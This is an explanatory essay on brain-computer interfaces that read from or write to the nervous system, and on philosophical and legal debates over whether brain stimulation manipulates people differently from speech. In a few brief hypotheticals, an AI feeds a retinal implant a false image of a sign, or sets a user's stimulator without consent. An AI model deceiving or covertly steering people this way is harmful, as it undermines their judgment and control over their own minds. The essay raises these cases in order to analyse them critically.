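# Neural interfaces that read the brain and interfaces that write to it: does the direction change how a person can be influenced?

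## How neural interfaces read from and write to the nervous system

A neural interface is a device that exchanges signals with the brain, the spinal cord or the nerves. Some interfaces record the electrical activity of nerve cells and translate it into typed words or the movement of a cursor. Others pass current into nervous tissue to change what the cells do, which can let a deaf person hear or ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Engineers call the two directions reading and writing, and the National Academies' *Brain-Machine and Related Neural Interface Technologies* (2023), the proceedings of a September 2022 workshop, uses the same terms throughout. The word "reading" somewhat overstates what these devices can do. Leigh Hochberg, a neurologist who works on them, told the workshop that he did not expect them to decode "unconstrained thought" in the foreseeable future.

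Machine-learning models already translate the signals that interfaces read from the brain. At the same workshop, the computer scientist Rajesh Rao described a "brain co-processor", an AI that would take input from the brain and from outside sources such as cameras or the internet, and send stimulation back. People disagree about whether such an AI would influence a person differently from an AI whose output the person reads and judges, and much of the disagreement depends on what the devices physically do.

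A read-out interface records neural activity and decodes it into an output. A write-in interface changes neural activity by stimulation. *From vision to reality* (2024), a Council of the European Union research paper on brain-computer interfaces, also includes a class for devices that do both. Engineers call such a device closed-loop when it adjusts its stimulation to the activity it records.

### From electrode to sentence

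Casey Harrell has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, and he can no longer speak intelligibly. In 2023 surgeons placed four small grids of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls the muscles used for speech. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* describes his case for a general audience. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly two years of his use of the device, most of it at home with no researcher in the room.

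When Harrell tries to say a word, neurons near the electrodes fire, and each firing produces a brief voltage spike. The system samples the voltage 30,000 times a second and reduces it to two features per electrode. One is how often the voltage crosses a threshold, a sign that a nearby cell has fired, and the other is the signal's power in the frequency band where spikes appear. The 256 electrodes together produce 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds. A neural network, the decoder, uses these numbers to estimate the probabilities of the 39 sounds of American English every 80 milliseconds. Language models then pick the most likely string of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on a screen as he tries to speak, and a synthesizer trained to match his pre-illness voice can speak the finished sentence.

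The system correctly decoded one sentence as "can you turn on the air conditioning i am getting hot". It decoded another as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which Harrell marked as mostly correct. The second example shows that decoders that rely on language models can make errors that still read fluently. Of 183,060 sentences, the system got 53.3% right at once, Harrell corrected another 12.9%, and he rated 26.1% as mostly correct, which leaves about 8% wrong. On sentences that researchers asked him to repeat, word accuracy reached 99.2%. Card and colleagues acknowledge that the system did less well in free conversation than in these tests, and that one participant cannot show how well the method would work in other people.

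Two features of this arrangement matter for influence. The device produces output only when Harrell tries to speak. That output appears on a screen, where he can read it, change it with his eyes or a cursor, and rate it. His ratings also determine which of his everyday sentences are later used to train the decoder, so he and the decoder adapt to each other.

### From current to sensation

Writing sends signals the other way, from the device into the nervous system. Designers choose a target, place an electrode next to it, and set the strength of the current and the rate of the pulses. The pulses make nearby cells fire or stop firing. That change spreads through the circuits the cells belong to, with its effects becoming less certain at each step, until the person feels something, moves, or notices a change in mood.

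The cochlear implant is an everyday example of an interface that writes to the nervous system. In many deaf people, the hair cells that turn sound into nerve signals have died, but the auditory nerve still works. A microphone picks up sound, a processor splits it into bands of pitch, and electrodes threaded into the inner ear stimulate the nerve directly. Broadly, the choice of electrode determines the pitch, and a stronger current makes the sound louder. In *Ethical and social aspects of neural prosthetics*, a review of the field, the philosopher Glannon (2021) stresses that recipients need training before they can hear well with the device. Visual implants also require learning, because they typically produce phosphenes, spots of light with no object behind them, which the user has to learn to interpret as a scene.

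PRIMA, a retinal implant from the company Science Corp., works the same way. The wearer's glasses project near-infrared light onto a chip 2 millimeters square under the retina. The chip converts the light into current, which replaces the signals from light-sensing cells that disease has destroyed. According to the company's summary of a trial with 38 patients, participants read an average of 25.5 more letters on an eye chart, and 84% reported that they could read letters, numbers and words.

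Electrodes in the brain itself are harder to control. An operator can set the exact place, amplitude, frequency and timing of stimulation and still not know what the person will feel. Kozai (2026) explains why in *We Learned to Read. We Never Learned to Write*. Current travels along nerve fibers that pass by the electrode, so increasing the current activates a wider and different set of cells instead of more of the same ones. Raising the pulse rate may quiet the tissue it was meant to activate, because cells that excite their neighbors stop keeping up at around 15 to 20 pulses a second, while cells that inhibit their neighbors keep going above 100. Under continuous stimulation, the sensation fades within about a minute.

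Kozai's title overstates the case, since PRIMA and the cochlear implant do write usable signals. They probably succeed because of where they write. The retina and the inner ear are orderly sheets of cells at the start of a sensory pathway, so healthy tissue further along can do most of the processing. An electrode in the cortex enters that pathway partway through, where nobody has a good account of the neural code.

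### What a stimulator cannot specify

Suppose someone wants a person to believe that the bank is closed. They could display the sentence "The bank is closed" on a screen. Because its meaning comes from a shared language, everyone who knows the language would understand it the same way. The person could understand it without believing it, ask who wrote it, or walk to the bank and check.

No combination of place, amplitude, frequency and timing can convey a particular belief about a bank, and a current pulse cannot itself be true or false. Such a belief draws on the person's concepts of banks and opening hours and memories of a particular street, among other things. It is presumably spread over a great many cells and arranged differently in each person. Nobody knows which cells those are, and even if somebody did, an electrode that excites everything near it would be a poor tool for selecting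 them.

The work closest to content in the National Academies workshop came from the psychologist Michael Kahana, who studies memory in patients with electrodes in place. His team could often predict from brain activity the category of word a person was about to recall, and he suggested that stimulation might bias recall toward some categories. This was only a suggestion, and even if it worked, it would make a person more likely to think of animals, for example, without giving them any information about animals.

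Stimulation can get around this limit by conveying a proposition through text. A PRIMA wearer can read, so if the glasses receive an image of a sign saying that the bank is closed, the wearer can learn this through the electrodes. The stimulation supplies only the shapes of the letters, and the wearer still reads them, understands them and decides whether to believe the message.

### Percepts and states

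Write-in devices fall into two groups. One delivers percepts, the sensations a person experiences, such as a sound, a spot of light or a touch on the finger of a robotic hand. The other modulates states such as mood, urges and the control of movement. Glannon makes a related distinction between devices that restore a lost function and devices that modulate the brain, but for questions of influence, the relevant distinction is whether a device gives a person something to interpret or changes the person doing the interpreting.

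Deep brain stimulation is the best-known interface that writes to the brain. A surgeon places electrodes in structures far below the cortex, and a battery-powered unit sends them current. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and researchers have tried it for severe depression. Transcranial magnetic stimulation requires no surgery and uses a coil held against the head to induce current in the brain. Rao told the workshop about an experiment that combined reading and writing. One person, wearing a cap of electrodes, imagined moving a hand, and the system passed the signal to a magnetic coil over a second person's head. The second person's hand then moved.

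The groups overlap somewhat, since a pleasant sound can lift a mood and some stimulation aimed at movement makes the skin tingle. But the typical cases differ sharply. A person who sees a phosphene can wonder what it means, while a person whose stimulator has made them more cheerful may notice only that their day is going better.

### Which devices exist in late 2026

Interfaces that write to the nervous system are older and far more common in the clinic than those that read from it. Cochlear implants are routine, and deep brain stimulation has been in use for 30 years or more, according to the Council of the European Union. Americans received 20 million sessions of magnetic stimulation for depression between 2008 and 2022, according to one estimate reported at the National Academies workshop. The PRIMA vision implant won clearance for sale in 30 European countries in July 2026. According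 to Stan (2026), in *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant*, the company is still seeking approval in the United States through a route for devices that serve small groups of patients.

Visual implants in the cortex are further off, and the publicity around them is a poor guide to their progress. In a statement reported on November 1, Musk said Neuralink's Blindsight implant was ready and only waiting for regulators (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness*). A month later he said the first operation was imminent. But the company has published no human data and registered no trial for vision (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*). Implants that produce sensations of touch by stimulating the cortex, and closed-loop stimulators for depression, have been used in people only in research studies.

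Read-out implants have barely entered the market. China approved one called NEO in early 2026, after a trial with 32 patients whose hands were weakened or paralyzed by spinal injury. The implant works with an air-driven glove that helps the hand grasp. Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) calls it the first implanted brain-computer interface on sale anywhere, which is true only if stimulators are excluded. American devices remain in trials. Neuralink has implanted its read-out device in more than 30 people. In November it got permission for a pivotal trial, the large study that normally precedes an application for approval, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Paradromics announced in September that the first user of its speech implant had talked to her grandchildren by phone.

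So when researchers call reading more advanced than writing, they mean that it carries more detail. Reading has progressed quickly. In 2022 Hochberg put the vocabulary of speech decoders at about 50 words, and Harrell now has 125,000. Reading is ahead partly because the field concentrated on it and did less work on writing, according to Anna Wang Roe, a colleague whom Kozai quotes. Reading is also easier to learn from data. A decoder gets thousands of examples in which the right answer is known, because the person was trying to say a sentence on a screen, and a language model can fill gaps in a noisy signal. A stimulator gets feedback only from what the person reports or does, and nothing in the tissue corrects its errors the way a language model corrects a decoder's.

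### What would count as manipulation

Philosophers use "manipulation" for influence that lies somewhere between honest persuasion and force. They disagree about what sets it apart, and their main accounts classify neural devices differently.

On one account, manipulation is influence that changes what people believe or want without engaging their capacity to weigh reasons. Stimulation that creates an urge seems to be a clear case. But this account also covers much harmless influence, such as cheerful music in a café, and it leaves out the skilled swindler, who relies on the victim to reason carefully from false premises.

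Accounts that define manipulation as trickery fit the swindler's case better. On these accounts, manipulating people means leading them into a mistake, such as a false belief, an unwarranted fear or attention to the wrong thing. An AI that feeds a retinal implant the image of a sign that isn't there would be manipulating the wearer in this sense, even though the wearer's reasoning works properly. It is harder to say whether an artificial urge is a mistake, because that depends on whether urges can be unwarranted in the way that beliefs can.

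The third account is based on pressure. Sulking, nagging and emotional blackmail work by making refusal unpleasant, and they can work even when the target understands exactly what is going on. A device that caused mild discomfort until its user agreed to something would fit this account, but past some level of discomfort it would be coercion. The weakness of this account is that it does not cover lies.

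Choosing between these accounts requires looking at the evidence first. Whichever is right, we can ask whether an input passes through the person's judgment, whether the person can notice it, and whether the person can reject it. These questions are easy to confuse because the answer to all three is usually yes for ordinary speech, but the answers can differ for stimulation.

| Input | Passes through judgment? | Can the person notice it? | Can the person reject it? |
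|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence on a screen | Yes | Yes, though its purpose may stay hidden | Yes, by disbelieving it or looking away |
| Letters seen through a retinal implant | Yes, once the wearer reads them | Yes, but a false image might pass for a real one | Yes, by disbelieving them or taking off the glasses |
| A hand movement caused by a magnetic pulse | No | Yes | Not at the moment of the pulse |
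| A gradual lift in mood from deep brain stimulation | No, though the person can reflect on it later | Perhaps not as the work of the device | Only with control over the settings |

In this table, "reject" can mean either refusing to believe or act on an input that has reached a person, or stopping it from reaching them. A reader can easily do both. Someone with an implant may be able to stop the input, but doing so could seriously harm them. Brandy Ellis, who has had deep brain stimulation for depression since 2011, told the National Academies workshop that she began to fall ill again when her battery once ran flat, and that losing the device would put her life at risk.

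## The view that writing into the brain differs in kind

The view that brain stimulation is a special kind of influence rests on how the influence reaches a person, and it doesn't require believing that electrodes can install opinions. A person who reads an AI's output can weigh it against what they already know before it changes their mind. If an AI stimulates that person's brain instead, the change may come before they can judge it, and they may never get the chance. The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel gave this view its best-known form in a 2014 article, where they argued that the law protects bodies thoroughly but minds only piecemeal.

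### Two routes into a mind

Bublitz and Merkel call an influence indirect when it reaches a person through the senses (quoted in Ligthart, 2025, *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*). This includes stimuli a person never consciously notices, because the person's own psychological mechanisms still process them. A direct influence, such as a drug or an electric current, reaches the brain by another route. Its effect is mainly a physical or chemical reaction, which one can explain without mentioning anything the person perceived.

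With those definitions in place, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. An indirect influence passes through the person's own psychology, which can question, alter or reject it before it changes what they believe or want.
2. A direct influence bypasses that psychology.
3. So people have less control over what a direct influence does to them.
4. Everyone has a right to determine their own state of mind, and other people infringe it when they seriously undermine that control.
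5. So the law should presume that direct interventions without consent are unlawful.

Bublitz himself finds the word "direct" misleading. In a comment published alongside Focquaert and Schermer's *Moral Enhancement* (2015), he compares someone who watches psychedelic patterns through virtual-reality glasses with someone who sees the same patterns after swallowing a drug. The light acts on the brain almost at once, while the drug must first pass through the gut and blood, so the glasses are more direct in the everyday sense. He also rejects the idea that talking changes the mind while stimulation changes the brain, since every change in the mind is also a change in the brain. He focuses instead on the route, because people have more control over what comes in by some routes than by others.

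The third premise requires only a modest kind of control. Nobody simply chooses their thoughts, and Bublitz and Merkel concede that people cannot concentrate, remember or change their beliefs at will. Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues (2023), in *The Mystery of Mental Integrity*, compare the remaining control to quality control, in which a person checks whether new information fits with what they already believe and value. Such checks can fail in more than one way, and *What is Criminal Rehabilitation?* lists possible complaints about influences that bypass perception: they may be hidden from the recipient, hard to monitor or impossible to resist. These problems don't always occur together. For example, a hand movement caused by a magnetic pulse is irresistible but obvious.

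People also have more control over influences they consciously perceive than over subliminal messages, which still count as indirect. Bublitz thinks people have more control even over subliminal messages than over an electric current in the brain, because evolution shaped the brain to process what the senses deliver. He admits that this is an empirical assumption that may have exceptions, and he offers no measurements. Neil Levy and Thomas Douglas reject the moral weight he gives to the distinction between direct and indirect influences. One of Levy's reasons is that people also lack control over many influences they perceive.

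The fourth premise rests on self-ownership. Bublitz and Merkel point out that people who believe we own our bodies have even more reason to believe we own our minds, since a mind is more central to being a person. This supports a right over one's own mind, but the distinction between direct and indirect influences is still needed to determine which influences infringe that right.

### From the argument to a law

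In *Why Means Matter*, Bublitz argues that the law should treat direct and indirect interventions into other people's minds differently. It should prohibit direct ones without consent, with few exceptions, and presume that indirect ones are permissible, especially when they are exercises of free speech. Under this rule, an AI would presumptively be allowed to argue with someone but not to stimulate their brain without consent.

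His second objection is that direct interventions misappropriate mechanisms of the brain. He seems to mean that an argument lets a person's faculties work as usual, while an electrical current uses them as parts of someone else's device. If that is right, a direct intervention could be objectionable even when the person had some way to resist it. But the objection needs an account of what a brain mechanism is properly for, which is hard to give for mood. It also may not apply to stimulating a deaf person's auditory nerve, since that arguably puts the nerve to its proper use.

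Ligthart accepts for the sake of argument that direct interventions leave less room for control, but denies that directness should decide what a right to mental integrity covers. European human rights law already treats threats of violence and published defamation as possible infringements, and both work through the eyes and ears. A right that covered only direct interventions would therefore protect people less than current law does. Ligthart would consider directness later, when a court decides whether an infringement was justified. This more cautious use of the distinction would still make covert stimulation harder to defend than covert advertising.

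### Reading threatens privacy, writing threatens agency

Bublitz and Merkel wrote about interventions of every kind, including drugs. In 2023, Xiao-Yu Sun and Bin Ye applied a similar contrast to brain-computer interfaces. According to Morente Parra's *BCI, Personal Identity and Autonomy. Ulysses on the Ship of Theseus*, they argued that the ethical problems depend on which way the information flows, and that interfaces that write pose the greatest threat to personal identity and agency. Morente Parra agrees. She writes that a device that reads mainly endangers privacy and mental integrity, because it extracts data about the person, while a device that writes can alter how the person makes decisions or produce responses they do not fully control.

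Her title combines two old stories. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he said later, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. The ship of Theseus had so many parts replaced that people wondered whether it was still the same ship. Someone who agrees to a stimulator that changes their personality is like both Ulysses and the ship. They bind their future self by consenting, but the device may have partly shaped the self who later wants it kept on or taken out. Morente Parra concludes that informed consent may not be enough to protect the user. A persuasive book can also change who someone is, but the reader can stop halfway and question its argument.

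The worry is serious, but she overstates what the devices can do. She describes them as inserting commands that "rewrite" the brain, but her main example, deep brain stimulation, cannot specify a belief or a decision. Her article also praises a European project in which a patient with a bionic hand regained a sense of touch and could tell textures apart while blindfolded. Restoring that sense required writing signals into the patient's nervous system, and it is hard to see how this threatened the patient's agency.

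### Giving a person reasons

Philosophers had been having a version of this argument about moral enhancement, the attempt to make people behave better by means such as drugs or brain stimulation. John Harris objected that it could take away the freedom to do wrong, without which doing right loses much of its value. Robert Sparrow objected that biomedical methods treat a person as an object to adjust, whereas teachers have to respond to reasons. A pupil can tell the teacher that an argument is bad, and the teacher may have to give it up, but a person given a drug has no argument to refute.

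The legal scholar Elizabeth Shaw develops the point about reasons in a comment published with Schermer and Focquaert's reply, also titled *Moral Enhancement* (2015). Moral dialogue succeeds only if listeners themselves find the argument persuasive. They may be unable to reject an inconvenient conclusion even though they wish they could, but Shaw does not think this makes them less autonomous. A direct intervention changes a person without giving them a reason to change, so whoever administers it has to obtain their consent beforehand and their endorsement afterward.

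Shaw also distinguishes undermining someone's autonomy from failing to respect it. If a woman's hormone levels fall naturally and she loses her taste for risk, nobody has given her a reason to change, but she is not obviously less autonomous. If somebody secretly lowers her hormones to make her more cautious, the physical change could be the same, but that person has failed to respect her autonomy. So part of what is wrong with covert stimulation may be how one person treats another, which a description of the brain alone would leave out.

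Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer, whose article on moral enhancement prompted these comments, instead distinguish treatments by how much they need the person's own participation. They consider cognitive behavioral therapy active, because nothing happens unless the patient works at it, and deep brain stimulation passive, with drugs somewhere in between. The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Focquaert & Schermer* reports their concern that passive treatments are more likely to change a person's identity radically or without the person noticing. They hold that directness matters only because direct interventions tend to be passive.

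They argued partly that therapy works gradually, so a patient who dislikes its effects can stop. Shaw replies that a weekly injection could also work gradually, while one talk by a car crash victim might reform a reckless driver immediately. She adds that hypnosis and subliminal messages are indirect in Bublitz and Merkel's sense but give a person no good reason to change. Schermer and Focquaert largely accept this. They put hypnosis toward the passive end of their scale and subliminal messages at the very end, and say they would rather stop using the terms "direct" and "indirect".

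The philosopher Simon Gaus questions what Focquaert and Schermer mean by "active". People can protect themselves by refusing to take part only if they know they are taking part in something, and children mostly don't know when adults are shaping their characters. If active interventions require this awareness, much of ordinary moral education is passive, but if they don't, being active offers little protection. Focquaert and Schermer reply that active interventions do require awareness, but they deny that good moral education is passive, since people can hardly learn to reason about morality without paying attention. This seems right for teaching someone to argue, but less so for what a child picks up from watching a kind parent.

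Gaus also doubts that gradual consent is better than consent given once. A patient who decides again each week, as the changes build up, cannot be sure that the treatment has not influenced the decision. Deciding about the whole treatment in advance avoids this problem. The problem applies to any stimulator that acts on mood, because the person reviewing the treatment is already under its influence.

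Bublitz himself objects that the active-passive distinction misses what matters, which is control. Watching a film takes little effort, but film is a normal way of influencing opinion. Someone on LSD may be working hard to make sense of what is happening to them. He concedes that a person who sets their own deep brain stimulator keeps their autonomy, even though the effects set in by themselves, and that problems arise only when other people control the device without the user's consent. If so, part of the case against writing to the brain is a case against someone else controlling the device. An AI that chose the settings would raise the same problem, unless the user had agreed to it and could overrule it.

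### Inputs that seem to come from within

A different argument for the view starts from deception. *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment* (Parsell, 2005) sets out the philosopher Kim Sterelny's account of why people check what they get from the outside world. Animals that live in groups depend on each other for information, and some of them cheat. In one of Sterelny's examples, a young baboon sees an adolescent dig up a tuber and screams as if under attack. The young baboon's mother chases the adolescent away, leaving the tuber for her offspring. Humans depend on each other far more than baboons do, so they developed guards against deception, such as phoning the referees named on a job application.

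People do not usually guard against their own memories in this way. They endorse what comes from their own minds almost automatically, which is reasonable as long as nobody else can interfere with it. Parsell remarks that someone is much more likely to tamper with your diary than with your brain, but accepts that a brain could be manipulated.

An implant could change those odds without changing the habit of trust. In *Memento's Revenge*, the philosopher Andy Clark imagines one that rotates shapes for a player of the video game Tetris. With an ordinary console, the player sees the rotated shape on a screen. With the implant, the player gets the result by introspection, as one consults a mental image. Clark argues that such a device could count as part of the player's mind, and one of his conditions is that the player accepts what it delivers without much scrutiny. He thinks the implant would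 meet his conditions but looking things up on Google with a phone would not.

The feature Clark regards as a sign of good integration looks like a security problem on Sterelny's account. If a company can update the implant's software, the user could receive an outsider's message and trust it like one of their own thoughts. This inference combines the two accounts, and neither philosopher tested it. It also applies only to inputs that feel internal, such as a hunch or a change of mood, and not to a spot of light, which seems to be out in the world. Parsell suggests that people can leave some of the checking of inputs to their surroundings, and a separate device that logged every pulse would be one way to do so.

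### A touch on the fingertip and a lift in mood

Suppose a woman with a robotic hand feels pressure on her index finger because electrodes are stimulating her cortex. The signal did not come through a sense organ, so by Bublitz and Merkel's definition it is a direct intervention. Yet she can wonder whether the hand is holding anything and look down to check. This case counts against the second premise, because she can still use her judgment even though the stimulation bypassed her skin.

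An experiment that Zohny and colleagues describe shows the same thing with light. Three people played a game like Tetris together. Two of them could see whether a falling block needed turning, and they told the third by stimulating the visual part of that person's brain, which the person saw as a flash. The senders sometimes gave false signals on purpose, so the receiver had to consider whether to believe the flash. Zohny and colleagues conclude that a signal can bypass the senses and still leave a person able to assess it.

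Defenders of the distinction should probably reclassify stimulated percepts as indirect influence, since the person does perceive something. Otherwise a political speech would influence most of its audience indirectly but a listener with a cochlear implant directly, and no sensible law would treat the two differently. But the distinction would then divide devices that write into those that produce percepts and those that affect the brain in other ways, instead of separating devices that write from devices that read.

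Suppose a stimulator gradually makes a man more cheerful. The second premise holds up well here, because the current gives him nothing to interpret or doubt. The argument also handles this case better than a rival definition by Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, which Ligthart criticizes. Under their definition, something threatens mental integrity only if it causes physical or psychological harm, and secretly making someone happier may not harm them. An account based on control can explain why doing so would still be wrong.

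The mood case instead raises doubts about the third premise. People have little control over their moods, and a man who could adjust his own stimulator would have more than most. Whether stimulation reduces his control depends on who sets the device and whether he can tell what it is doing.

The fourth premise, which locates the wrong in the loss of control, also comes under some pressure. *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* describes a case in which someone stimulates the brain of a gloomy man called Lucien while he sleeps. The procedure is unreliable, so the intruder doesn't control his mood. In another version, Lucien knows about the plan and could stop it by locking his bedroom door, but never gets around to it. The stimulation still seems wrong in both versions. Bublitz and Merkel could answer that an unlocked door is not consent, and that Lucien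 had no control once the stimulation began. That seems correct, but it would be equally true if the intruder had played cheerful music to him all night.

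## The view that the route of influence does not matter

Neil Levy's parity principle holds that whether an intervention in someone's mind is wrong depends on how it affects the person, not on the means used. For example, cheerful music might lift a sleeping man's mood about as much as a current passed through his brain. If the two affect him in the same way, Levy thinks they deserve the same moral verdict. Someone who accepts the principle can still condemn many uses of brain stimulation, but whatever makes those uses wrong would also make a conversation with the same effect wrong.

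### Two versions of the parity principle

Levy set out a strong and a weak version of the principle in his 2007 book *Neuroethics*. The strong version rests on the extended mind thesis, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with a failing memory who writes things down in a notebook and looks them up when other people would remember them. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for others, so it counts as part of his mind.

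Levy reasons that if minds extend into the world in this way, then altering the external things people think with is ethically on a par with altering their brains, other things being equal. Tearing a page out of Otto's notebook would be like erasing one of his memories. Interventions in the brain would then no longer be the only interventions in the mind.

The weak version makes no claim about where the mind is. *Against Strong Ethical Parity* (Heinrichs, 2017) compares it with the strong version. It holds that altering external props is on a par with altering the brain exactly to the extent that the reasons for objecting to brain alteration also apply to altering the props. For example, an objection to a brain intervention because it was done in secret applies equally to secretly rewriting Otto's notebook. An objection that surgery can cause bleeding does not apply to the notebook.

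Someone who rejects the extended mind thesis, perhaps because they think Otto's notebook is only a tool, loses the strong version's reason for parity. The weak version still stands because it needs only the claim that thinking depends on things outside the head. Levy accepts the extended mind thesis but is willing to rely on the weak version in his book. The philosophers Joseph DeMarco and Paul Ford agree that thinking depends on things outside the head, but they reject the strong version and substantially modify the weak one. Heinrichs describes their modified version as weaker still.

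Heinrichs argues that the strong version fails even if the extended mind thesis is true, because it also needs the premise that everything contributing to the workings of a mind has equal moral value. He takes a counterexample from Clark's own work. A baseball fielder catches a high ball by running so that it seems to travel in a straight line, so he doesn't have to calculate its path. The ball's flight is therefore part of how he solves the problem. Yet knocking the ball off course would only break the rules of the game, while disrupting the fielder's visual cortex would probably be assault.

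Otto's notebook matters morally because Otto does, and he would still matter if he lost it. Heinrichs allows that a device can be almost as morally important as brain tissue if nothing else could do its job. He imagines a hearing implant, fitted early in life, that doctors could never replace. Tampering with it would harm its owner as much as tampering with a natural inner ear would.

Heinrichs accepts the weak version but points out that it offers no positive reasons for judging any particular device. It tests consistency by requiring critics of brain stimulation to state their objection and check whether it also applies to advertising or psychotherapy. Bublitz and Merkel could pass this test if direct interventions do leave people with less control. Levy doubts that they do, and adds that some direct interventions are morally harmless.

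### Greely on treatment and prison

In a 2008 article about criminal justice, the legal scholar Henry Greely claimed more bluntly that there is no qualitative difference between acting on an offender's brain directly, with a drug or a device, and acting on it indirectly, through cognitive therapy or prison. Fuselli (2021), in *Neurocorrection*, calls this the equivalence thesis. Greely was discussing, among other things, an Italian team's use of deep brain stimulation to treat aggression that drugs had failed to control in patients with intellectual disabilities. Some of the patients improved enough to leave the institution where they lived.

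Greely limited the claim to interventions that work, carry acceptable risks, and have the voluntary agreement of an informed, competent adult, so it does not support secret stimulation. Other writers have gone further and defended compulsory treatment, partly by arguing that it may threaten an offender's autonomy less than prison does. But prison restricts autonomy so heavily that a treatment could restrict it less and still be much worse than talking to someone.

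In *Direct Brain Interventions to “Treat” Disfavored Human Behaviors* (2012), Greely expected people to accept direct interventions readily when a brain disease causes the behavior. He thought it was harder to decide what to do about behavior that society dislikes but does not usually regard as a disease. Dividing the cases this way makes the purpose of an intervention a more difficult issue than its route.

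Bublitz and Merkel reject the equivalence. As Fuselli reports their argument, a person's "cognitive machinery" processes ordinary stimuli according to its own dispositions, while direct interventions change the machinery itself. This account of direct interventions fits a mood stimulator better than a stimulated touch on the fingertip. Ordinary experience can also change the machinery. Therapy for a spider phobia, for example, is supposed to alter how the patient reacts to spiders.

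### The calming spray and the green walls

In *Neural and Environmental Modulation of Motivation* (2018), Douglas asks whether anyone can explain the difference between two imaginary ways of calming prisoners. One prison superintendent announces that she will release a visible, odorless spray into the corridors, which changes activity in a region of the brain and so reduces extreme aggressive impulses. Another announces that she will paint the corridors a soothing green, and seeing the walls has the same effect. Violence falls in both prisons. Douglas stipulates that both methods are lawful and safe, and that their effects last equally long and prevent equally serious harm.

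He expects most people to object to the spray. He sees nothing wrong with the walls, and he addresses his argument only to people who agree. Secrecy and side effects cannot explain the difference, because both superintendents announce their plans and neither method has significant side effects.

The calming spray enters the prisoners' bodies, so Douglas adds a third case to test how much of the objection to it depends on this. In this case, a superintendent sprays a drug that makes prisoners with a virus less infectious but no healthier. The drug invades the body as much as the calming spray does, yet Douglas suspects that most people would object to it less. If so, part of the objection to the calming spray must concern what it does to the prisoners' minds. He then looks for something about this mental interference that distinguishes the calming spray from the walls.

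One candidate came from Merkel, who suggested that people may exert influence only within their proper sphere. A superintendent may choose the color of her walls, but the chemistry of a prisoner's brain is none of her business. Douglas asks why. If the answer is that prisoners own their bodies, the objection concerns bodily interference, and it applies equally to the antiviral spray. If the answer concerns their minds, it has to allow that she may change what a man thinks by telling him he will be released tomorrow, and that she may make prisoners less aggressive through classes. There would have to be something wrong with the way the spray works on the mind. That would presumably be wrong for anyone to do, so the idea of a proper sphere would add nothing.

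Merkel's suggestion is stronger as an argument about law. He and Bublitz point out that people have a protected interest in painting their houses and designing their shops as they like, even when they do so to affect visitors. Nobody normally has such an interest in secretly spraying others with the hormone oxytocin or holding a magnetic coil over their heads. A ban on calming colors would therefore restrict a freedom that many people use, while a ban on calming sprays would restrict almost no one. Bublitz could keep his view that the law should treat the two methods differently even if he accepted that they interfere with the mind equally. Douglas explicitly leaves questions of law aside.

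Another candidate is that the spray fails to engage reason. John Harris and Robert Sparrow object to biomedical moral enhancement on roughly this ground. Douglas notes that the spray may leave prisoners more room to reason, because a man who is less angry can think about what he is doing. The objection must therefore be that the drop in aggression itself does not come about through reasoning. A class in which prisoners read novels and came to sympathize with victims of violence would differ from the spray in this respect, but the green walls would not, because they don't calm people by giving them a reason to be calm.

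Douglas gets this result partly by assuming that the color works through a "brute subconscious mechanism". He sets aside the possibility that a calming color gives people with some aesthetic sense a reason to feel calm. Some real surroundings may engage reason in this way, but plenty of others, such as dim lighting or background noise, probably mostly don't.

The remaining difference is perception, which Douglas considers the most promising. The walls work only if prisoners see them, while the spray would work even on a prisoner whose eyes were shut. But a descriptive difference doesn't matter morally without some further reason, and Douglas considers two explanations of why this one might.

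The first is transparency. People can watch how others are influencing them if the influence passes through their senses. But the spray is visible too, so prisoners can tell when it is in the air. They cannot observe how it calms them, but the same is mostly true of the walls, because they notice only the green color and the rest happens outside their awareness.

The second is resistibility. A prisoner could resist the walls at three points:

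- He could avoid looking at them, but in a painted corridor he would have to keep his eyes closed for long periods. He could avoid the spray by wearing a gas mask, and Douglas stipulates that the two precautions are equally burdensome.
- He could look at the wall and refuse to believe that it is green. Hardly anyone thinks people have this kind of control over what they see.
- He could accept that it is green and resist becoming calmer. Since the process is subconscious, he could do so only indirectly, for example by working himself into a rage, and Douglas stipulates that this would work equally well against the spray.

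If none of these differences explains why the spray is worse, Douglas sees three options, all of them awkward. The first is to accept that the spray's effect on the mind is no more troubling than that of the walls, and that what is wrong with it is mainly physical. That would make it hardly worse than the antiviral spray, which seems false. The second is to condemn the walls too, which casts doubt on many ordinary ways of arranging people's surroundings. The third is to insist that the spray interferes with the mind in a worse way, though nobody can satisfactorily explain why. Douglas does not choose between them in the chapter. He has since argued in *Protecting Minds* that people have a right against interference with their minds.

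The comparison makes it hard to believe that the route matters in itself. It gives less guidance about actual devices, which rarely meet its stipulated conditions. A stimulator's pulses are invisible, and a person with an electrode in the brain has no equivalent of closing their eyes or putting on a gas mask. Defenders of Bublitz and Merkel could accept Douglas's whole argument about the prisons and reply that, outside thought experiments, inputs that bypass the senses are usually harder to detect and resist.

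### If nudges are innocent

In public policy, a "nudge" is a change to someone's surroundings that steers their choices by exploiting quick mental shortcuts. A cafeteria that puts vegetables at eye level is nudging its customers, because people tend to choose the food they notice first. A common defense of nudges is that they introduce no new kind of influence. Some food has to be at eye level, so the staff are only replacing one arrangement with another.

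Douglas, in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, puts the defense like this:

1. The influences that a nudge exerts on people's choices are of a kind that would have been present anyway.
2. An intervention does not wrong people if it exerts only influences of a kind that would have applied to their choices anyway.
3. So the nudge does not wrong them.

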